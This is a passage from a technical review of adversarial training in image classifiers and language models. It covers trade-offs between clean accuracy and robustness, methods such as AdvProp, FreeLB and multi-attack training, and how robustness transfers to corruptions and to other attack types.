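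*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 184 published robust networks with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points when only networks of the same design are compared. Two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The ImageNet comparison may understate the loss because its ordinary networks were trained with the original recipes, not the improved ones now available.

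### Predictive features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this loss may be unavoidable, because features that help on ordinary pictures may also be ones an attacker can change. They prove this for a simple artificial problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

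Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction opposite the label, so it predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy.

An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the expected value of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, and keeps its sign.

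| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No combination of the features avoids this conflict. Suppose the label is +1, the strong feature is correct, and the attacker has reversed the weak features. The input then looks exactly like an unattacked input with the label −1 and an incorrect strong feature. The classifier must give both inputs the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second only 5% of clean ones. Each point of clean accuracy that the classifier gives up can therefore gain at most 95 ÷ 5 = 19 points of robust accuracy:

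robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a fairly robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

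It is less clear that accuracy and robustness must conflict on photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues object that people recognise both the original and the perturbed picture, so a classifier that is accurate on both must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network that relies on fragile features will lose accuracy when training stops it from using them.

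### Correct labels can still raise the error

The other main explanation for the loss is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions. In their setting, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier to 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for 99% robust accuracy grows roughly in proportion to √d, and they prove that no learning method can do much better. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so by this rule a classifier for the larger pictures would need about seven times as many examples.

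This result helps explain why a CIFAR-10 network that fitted all its perturbed training images reached only 47% accuracy on perturbed test images, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on unmodified images falls.

Raghunathan and colleagues give an example in which robust training lowers clean accuracy. The correct answer for any number is the nearest whole number, so 1.9, 2 and 2.1 all have the answer 2. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers. Ordinary training on a few of them finds a straight line, which is also correct for unseen whole numbers. Robust training must give the same answer at 1.9, 2 and 2.1, so it fits a staircase, and with few examples it places the steps for unseen whole numbers badly. With enough data, the staircase becomes the better fit. Random perturbations caused a similar problem in small training sets, so the effect isn't limited to worst-case perturbations.

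Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem using a linear model in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. A simple case shows how a correctly labelled example can reduce accuracy. Suppose the output always equals the first of three features, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 0), and training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data.

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 0. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 0).
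2. A second example, (1, 1, 0), has the correct output 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 0).
3. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5.
4. If the features vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

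The second example rules out some wrong answers, but the preference for small weights then leads to a worse one. Enough further examples would determine all three weights and remove the error.

The two explanations predict different effects of more data, and the experimental results conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, whereas Tsipras and colleagues saw gains with small training sets turn into losses with larger ones. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training helped most with few images and did no harm with many. They attribute the disagreement on MNIST to different initial network weights, which made training more successful.

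Robust self-training further supports the data explanation. In this method, an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled pictures, and a second network trains adversarially on these and the original ones. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that this gave higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that more training pictures reduced clean and robust error in an adversarially trained vision transformer. More data evidently reduces the loss of clean accuracy, but these experiments don't establish that it would eliminate the loss.

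### AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes AdvProp, a method that raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by training on adversarial examples. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts had failed because clean and perturbed pictures produce different statistics inside a network. They used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. Training B3 only on perturbed pictures gave 78.2% clean accuracy, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. With a switch to clean pictures for the last part of training, B3 reached 81.5% and B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% that B7 reached with ordinary training.

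AdvProp trains on both kinds of picture throughout and separates them in the batch normalisation layers. For each feature, such a layer computes

output = scale × (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation + shift

The layer uses the current batch's mean and standard deviation during training, but at test time it uses running averages from training. The scale and shift are learned parameters.

Mixing the two kinds of picture can distort these statistics. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean pictures and 2 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In an equal mixture the mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.41. Before scaling and shifting, an average clean picture then gets a value of −0.71 instead of 0. AdvProp avoids this as follows:

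1. Take a batch of clean pictures.
2. Use PGD to make a perturbed copy of each picture, with the network running on a second, auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the clean pictures with the main normalisation layers and the loss on the perturbed copies with the auxiliary ones. The two kinds of picture share all other layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the network.
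5. After training, discard the auxiliary layers and use only the main ones for testing.

B7's accuracy improved on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It improved much more on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted pictures, and ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs chosen because they are difficult for networks.

| Test of EfficientNet-B7 | Ordinary training | AdvProp | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
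| ImageNet accuracy | 84.5% | 85.2% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet-C error score | 59.4% | 52.9% | 6.5 points |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 37.7% | 44.7% | 7.0 points |

A still larger network, B8, improved from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the best ImageNet result without extra training data. The gain did not depend on the exact attack. B7 reached 85.2% when PGD started from the original picture instead of a random point, and 85.3% when the attack had no limit on the total change per pixel.

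### Attack strength and network size

Small networks did better with weak perturbations and large ones with stronger perturbations. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for two budgets:

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, 1/255 | AdvProp, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
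| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points could be due to chance, but the gains of 0.5 points or more in the two larger networks form a consistent pattern. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong perturbations. Li and Spratling's narrow network had a similar problem with strong augmentation.

Separate normalisation improved clean accuracy less in larger networks. When trained on the same mixture with a single set of normalisation layers, B0 was 0.9 points less accurate than with AdvProp. B7 was only 0.1 points less accurate, and it still beat ordinary training by 0.6 points. Most of B7's gain on clean images therefore did not require separate normalisation, AdvProp's main innovation, although separate layers still helped on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A.

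On ResNets, by contrast, mixed training with a single set of layers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for the much deeper ResNet-200, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 and 0.8 points, respectively. Size alone cannot explain why mixed training helped B7, so the network's design probably matters too.

AdvProp doesn't remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. It is designed to improve clean accuracy, its perturbations are at most half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and half of its training images are clean. When Xie and colleagues tested the trained networks on clean images with the auxiliary layers, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.3% for B7 and from 77.1% to 73.7% for B0. Clean accuracy therefore improves only when the network uses the layers adjusted to clean images.

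### What remains at equal compute

AdvProp with five PGD steps needs about seven times as much computation per epoch as ordinary training. Five parts go into making the perturbations, one into training on them and one into training on the clean pictures. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, compared the methods on ResNet-50 with this cost taken into account:

| Training | Relative compute | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error score |
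|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 105 epochs | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| AdvProp, five steps, 15 epochs | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| AdvProp, one step | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3% |
| AdvProp, one step, 35 epochs | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4% |

With equal compute, standard AdvProp was far worse than ordinary training, partly because 15 epochs are too few for a network to learn ImageNet well by any method. Giving ordinary training three or seven times the usual compute would be a fairer comparison for AdvProp's users, but the table doesn't include it. Some of AdvProp's gain could therefore come from more training.

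Fast AdvProp saves compute by perturbing only 20% of the images, with one gradient step from a random start. It also uses the attack's gradient calculation to update the network's weights, so making the perturbation takes almost no extra compute. The perturbed images still need a second pass, so Mei and colleagues compensate by cutting training from 105 epochs to 87.

The shortcut at first caused a form of label leaking. Training accuracy was 88.0% on perturbed images and 73.3% on clean ones, because the batch statistics contained information about the labels. Shuffling the perturbed images between processors solved this. Mei and colleagues also had to give each original image equal weight and balance the update speeds of the different layers. Without these two changes, accuracy was 76.20%, the same as with ordinary training.

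The remaining gain in clean accuracy is small. Fast AdvProp added 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and nothing on ResNet-101. Perturbing a third of the images reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 76.0%, and perturbing half reduced it to 75.4%, because there was then time for fewer training epochs. When Mei and colleagues added Fast AdvProp to CutMix or Mixup, clean accuracy stayed about the same. The method improved results on corrupted images more consistently, lowering ImageNet-C error scores by 2 to 3 points on all three ResNets.

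### Transfer to new tasks

A robust network can be less accurate on its original task but more useful as a starting point for another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and robust ImageNet networks to 12 other sets of labelled pictures. They trained only a new final layer in one test and continued training the whole network in the other.

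| New task | Fixed, ordinary | Fixed, robust | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With fixed features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks. The gain averaged about 5 points but was less than 0.25 points on three tasks. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the average gain fell to about 0.75 points, and neither type of network was clearly better on four tasks. Salman and colleagues chose the best perturbation budget for each task, using separate runs to avoid picking a lucky result.

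The best perturbation budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks. The budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes across the image, not the change to each pixel. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, a budget of 3 changes each colour value by only about 2/255.

Resolution may explain why CIFAR gained most. CIFAR pictures have little fine detail after enlargement to ImageNet size, so a network that ignores fine detail loses little accuracy on them. When Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures from all 12 tasks to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the effect of robustness became much more similar across tasks. The advantage of robust features therefore depends partly on how much detail the new task requires.

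Lower ImageNet accuracy was still a disadvantage. Among six robust networks with the same perturbation budget, the one with 66.12% ImageNet accuracy reached 98.67% on CIFAR-10, while the one with 41.03% reached 95.99%. Robustness and ImageNet accuracy seem to help separately, and adversarial training increases robustness but lowers ImageNet accuracy.

### Perturbed word embeddings

Language models of the same period gained accuracy from adversarial training. A program cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and swapping words may change a sentence's meaning. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, instead perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words inside the model. For each batch, their method works as follows:

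1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for both the perturbation and the model's parameters.
3. Save the parameter gradient, then move the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within a fixed limit.
4. Repeat these two calculations several times, then update the model once with the average of the saved gradients.

The model learns from every perturbation along the way, not just the last one. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, the method raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. RoBERTa-large also improved from 64.44% to 65.36% on a set of difficult school science questions. These gains are on unmodified text, since the perturbed embeddings do not correspond to real sentences.

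With FreeLB, RoBERTa-large gained 3.6 points on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical and has about 8,500 training examples. It gained only 0.4 points on each of two tasks with more than 360,000 examples. Perturbations also helped most with little data in the image results, but the gain was just 0.5 points on one language task with 7,000 examples. FreeLB needs several gradient calculations per update, and the main comparisons do not give ordinary training the same extra compute.

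### Training on many crops

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) tested whether more varied crops could reduce the loss of accuracy on unmodified pictures caused by adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, then trained a final layer with labels. Their baseline, SimCLR, compares two crops of each picture, while EMP-SSL makes the features of 16 crops agree with their average. The crops ranged from 9 by 9 pixels to the full 32 by 32, and each had its own perturbation.

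| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crops, 500 epochs | 72.86% | 16.81% | 934 |
| 16 crops, 30 epochs | 76.55% | 28.49% | 530 |
| 2 crops, reused gradients, 167 epochs | 70.25% | 24.50% | 157 |
| 16 crops, reused gradients, 10 epochs | about 76% | 33.34% | 97 |

Sixteen crops gave higher clean and robust accuracy in less time. Fast AdvProp's reuse of gradients for both the attack and the weight update saved most of the remaining time. But the two methods have different training losses, so the number of crops may not explain the whole difference. In a closer comparison with the same loss, 16 fixed-size patches gave only 61% clean accuracy. That test also favoured varied crops, because the final layer used whole pictures, which the network trained on patches had not been trained on.

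Adversarial training still reduced accuracy on unmodified images. SimCLR reached 86.65% with ordinary training, about 14 points more than with adversarial training and 10 more than the best result in the table. The adversarially trained networks were also less robust than the FastAT Benchmark's PGD-trained ResNet-18, which used labels in training and was tested against the stronger AutoAttack.

### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

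Larger networks and datasets have not eliminated the loss of accuracy on unmodified images. In *VanillaBench*, the ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% clean accuracy. This is 4.6 points below the median ordinary network without extra training data and 13.1 below the best. The gap has narrowed, but part of that improvement comes from better network designs, which also help ordinary training.

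Training on perturbed pictures can also lower accuracy on unmodified ones for CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names, without training on those classes. Researchers often make it more robust by continuing its training on perturbed pictures from a smaller dataset. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes the resulting loss of accuracy as common.

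Accuracy can fall sharply on images unlike those used for the extra training. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares three versions of CLIP trained on perturbed Tiny-ImageNet images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the original model's clean accuracy was 42.55%, while the robust versions scored 16.36%, 18.14% and 21.10%. Their accuracy under PGD was only 11% to 13%, even with a perturbation budget of just 1/255. The large drop in clean accuracy probably reflects the narrow training set as well as the perturbations, since Tiny-ImageNet contains nothing like satellite images.

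*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) therefore uses perturbed web pictures with their original captions, which are closer to CLIP's pretraining data. With 100,000 such pairs, one CLIP model averaged 56.07% clean accuracy and 33.62% under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 across 14 datasets. Applying a similar loss to ImageNet pictures improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, so the gain over earlier methods seems to come from the broader data. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) goes further and uses PGD during CLIP's pretraining, on web pictures with both original and computer-written captions. It also adds a captioning task because early experiments suggested that this helped both clean and robust performance.

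*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (November 2026) measured how accuracy on unmodified images declines during training. It tested two networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ, which recognise where a photograph was taken by finding the best match in a collection. After three epochs of plain adversarial training, the share of unmodified images whose first match was correct had fallen by 9.5 percentage points for SuperVLAD and 6.9 for BoQ. With the paper's own method, ARAFT, the losses were 2.2 and 1.4 points.

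ARAFT's advantage over plain adversarial training depends on how much clean accuracy a user is willing to lose. With a limit of 5 points, ARAFT reached robust scores of 47.3% and 55.3%, while plain adversarial training produced no version of either network within the limit. Plain training eventually reached higher robust scores, 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points of clean accuracy.

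## Effects on robustness to changes left out of training

A deployed classifier will receive images with kinds of noise, weather and attack that it was not trained on. Most of the robustness gains described so far were measured on the same kind of change used in training. The occlusion test, for example, used larger versions of the training patches. On other kinds of change, the gains are usually smaller, and accuracy sometimes falls.

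### Networks trained on distorted photographs

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well networks and people classified degraded photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as "dog", "car" and "clock", so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Most experiments had five or six participants, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern, and then chose a category.

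The researchers first tested three standard networks with no training on distorted images. People did better than the networks on nearly every kind of distortion. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks began to favour particular answers, and one of them labelled almost all pictures with heavy noise "bottle".

They then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch in three ways:

- on a single kind of picture, such as blurred, rotated or noisy ones, for 100 epochs
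- on an equal mixture of uniform noise and one other kind of picture, for 200 epochs
- on every distortion except one kind of noise, for 200 epochs

Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

Each network trained on a single distortion far outperformed people on that distortion. On other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on normal pictures and sometimes worse. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to 6.25% on uniform noise, and the network trained on uniform noise did about as badly on salt-and-pepper noise. The two types of noise look much alike to people, although Geirhos and colleagues compared them only informally and did not measure human accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise.

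Adding uniform noise to the training data improved accuracy on a few distortions the networks had not seen. Longer training may explain this, because a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when trained for 200 epochs instead of 100.

The third experiment is the strongest test of whether training on a variety of distortions helps. A single network learned to handle all eight distortions it was trained on, but networks trained this way scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

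The pictures with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast, which made the test harder. The network that had not seen uniform noise had trained on grey pictures and on low-contrast ones, but never on either combined with noise. The combination may explain part of its failure. It may also have failed because a network can cope with salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring pure black or white pixels, which doesn't help when every pixel is slightly wrong.

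### Similar changes help each other

A comparable experiment on smaller pictures gave nearly the opposite result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on all the others they could reproduce and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on the omitted corruption was between 85% and 95%. On impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, it was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training.

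CIFAR-10-C is the easier of the two tests. An ordinary network still correctly classified over half of the CIFAR-10 pictures with impulse noise, while every network in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues was close to chance on any kind of noise left out of its training. CIFAR-10-C also contains several kinds of noise and blur, so leaving out one corruption usually leaves similar ones in the training set.

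Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much such resemblance matters. They describe each alteration by its average effect on the features that a trained network computes just before its final scores:

effect of an alteration = average of (features of the altered picture − features of the original)

Two alterations are similar if their effects are close together. To compare a whole augmentation method with a corruption, the researchers draw 100,000 alterations from the method, measure how far the effect of each is from the corruption's average effect, and keep the smallest distance. They use the smallest distance instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low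 unless almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations, five of shape or position and four of colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with alterations closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because it varies so much between normal pictures.

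Some training alterations resemble test corruptions that have different names. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an image that looks motion-blurred, and training on such images improved accuracy on motion-blurred pictures, while training on colour changes did not. Removing the exact test corruptions from the training set, as researchers commonly do, is therefore not enough to ensure that the test changes are unseen.

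To make a stricter test, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted their severity so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error on both sets. The table also includes Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a square patch, and DeepAugment, which alters an internal representation of the picture.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
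|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On a new set of corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix, which produces more varied images, kept more than half. The researchers chose the new corruptions before they saw how any of these methods performed on them. The new set does not seem to be harder in general, because five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error.

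The gains varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reduced the error on one kind of wave-like noise by 31 points, but on a pattern called inverse sparkles by only about 2. If the new set had lacked two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than ordinary training.

Similarity between the training alterations and the test corruptions does not explain every result. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks helped on ImageNet-C, although such pictures look unlike any of its corruptions. Variety may account for part of the correlation between similarity and robustness, since a method that combines more alterations is more likely to resemble any given corruption and may also help for other reasons.

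### Fine detail and broad changes

Yin and colleagues offer another explanation, based on which frequencies each change affects. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Relative to what a normal picture contains, random noise changes fine detail much more than fog or a loss of contrast does.

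They tested four networks on CIFAR-10-C. One trained with Gaussian noise, in which small changes to a pixel are more common than large ones, and another with adversarial perturbations. The figures are averages over the five levels of severity:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
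| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by about 25 points on shot noise, a different kind of noise, and lowered it by about as much on low-contrast pictures. Adversarial training had a similar pattern. It lowered accuracy less on low-contrast pictures than on clean ones, but about twice as much on foggy ones.

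Yin and colleagues argue that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. When they added only the broadest kind of noise to test pictures, the ordinary network had less than half the error of the two networks trained in these ways. With fine noise, those two did far better than the ordinary network. The researchers also tested a network trained without noise, using a filter to remove fine detail from every picture before it reached the network. The filter raised accuracy on glass blur to 87.7% but lowered it to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on low contrast, much as training with noise had done.

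The frequency explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have helped with fog if frequency were all that mattered. Instead, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the thickest. They suggest that a network can do without fine detail but not broad patterns, because most of the content of natural pictures is in the low frequencies.

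Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the test set includes both. This version improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Its remaining colour changes may still have resembled some of the corruptions, as the results of Mintun and colleagues would suggest.

Augmentation is still a dominant approach to handling corrupted images in 2026, according to *Suppress and Diversify*. In its tests with Gaussian noise and fog, features that withstood the corruption became scarcer in the deeper layers, which suggests that networks remain weak there.

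### Transfer between types of attack

Adversarial training can fail to transfer even to a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget, as catastrophic overfitting shows. A separate problem is transfer to an attack that follows different rules. The usual limit on each colour value is called an L-infinity limit. Two other common limits apply to the whole picture:

L2 size = √(sum of the squared changes)

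L1 size = sum of the absolute changes

These limits let an attacker change a few pixels a great deal. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each from 0 to 255. Under an L2 limit of 4,800, an attacker can change every value by about 12, or about 350 of them by 255. Under an L-infinity limit of 16, the attacker can change every value by up to 16 but none by more.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against five types of attack, each at six or seven strengths. Three types limited the change to the picture by its L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm. The fourth changed the values that the JPEG format uses to store a picture, and the fifth, an elastic attack, bent the picture by moving its pixels smoothly.

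Robustness to the elastic attack transferred poorly to other attacks. Networks trained against it were more accurate under elastic attacks than under the others, and training against its strongest versions lowered accuracy under all four other types of attack. Training with an L2 limit transferred better than training with an L-infinity limit, giving slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy under every other type.

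These comparisons depend on the strengths tested, because there is no natural way to match the strength of an elastic attack to that of an L2 attack. When Kang and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched ranges of strength, the L1 and elastic attacks looked more powerful than they had in the full results. They therefore drew only conclusions that held across a range of strengths.

### Training for several attacks at once

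An obvious remedy is to train on every type of attack that might occur. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two ways of doing this. The first trains on a perturbed copy of each image for every attack type, and the second trains only on the copy with the highest loss.

They tested both on CIFAR-10, pairing an L-infinity attack limited to 4/255 with one of two other attacks. The first had an L1 limit of 2,000/255, enough to change about eight colour values completely. The second shifted the picture by up to 3 pixels and rotated it by up to 30 degrees. In the table, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks in the pair.

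| Training | L-infinity and L1 | L-infinity and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attack only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, all copies | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, hardest copy | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the lower of the two scores that specialised networks reached, each against the attack it was trained on. Training on both attacks came within about 5 points of that score and did much better than training on only one. Robustness to one attack carried over unevenly to others. Under L-infinity attacks, the network trained on L1 attacks classified 53.4% of pictures correctly, while the one trained on rotations and shifts classified none correctly.

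Tramèr and Boneh prove that some conflict is unavoidable in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. An L-infinity attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can reverse all 10,000 weak features but not the strong one. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, such as from −1 to +1, but can shift the average of the weak ones by only 0.0002.

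The two attacks can produce identical inputs with different labels. If the label is +1 and the first attacker reverses the weak features, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If the label is −1 and the second attacker reverses the strong feature, the input is the same. No classifier can get both right, so average accuracy under the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier could reach by always giving the same answer. Photographs need not behave like this, but the proof shows that being robust to one attack can require a network to use features that make it vulnerable to another.

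A network trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks on MNIST appeared robust to all three, but scored only 52% when the researchers added attacks that do not use gradients. They traced this to a form of gradient masking. Most pixels in an MNIST image are blank, with a value of 0, and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise them above 0.3. The network had learned to ignore values below that threshold. L1 and L2 attacks can raise a few pixels above it, but the loss does not change until they cross it, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

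A network that resists each attack separately may not resist a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation with a weaker L-infinity perturbation, their best network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

The computation needed to make the perturbations grows in proportion to the number of attack types. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes choosing the type at random during training instead of computing all of them for every picture, on the assumption that the network needs to train on each type but not on all of them at once. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a way to cover several limits with less computation, in which researchers fine-tune a network only on L1 and L-infinity attacks and gain robustness to the limits in between.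 The paper itself proposes continuing to train a deployed network as new attacks appear, which does not depend on robustness transferring to them in advance.

### Erased house numbers and bad weather

Adversarial training also seems to be a poor substitute for training on erased pictures. Robey's 2024 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tested this on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The test pictures had black rectangles at random positions, up to half the picture's width and height. Two methods trained on pictures altered by the same erasing program, one using random alterations and the other searching for hard ones. On the erased pictures, both were more accurate than ordinary training or PGD adversarial training, by more than 10 points according to the text and close to 10 according to a caption. The experiment comes from a chapter based on *Model-Based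 Robust Deep Learning* (2020), so it may be several years older than the thesis.

Two of the methods trained on erasing, so this test involves a new kind of change only for the ordinary and PGD-trained networks. The result is evidence that resistance to small changes in every pixel helps a network little when part of the picture is missing.

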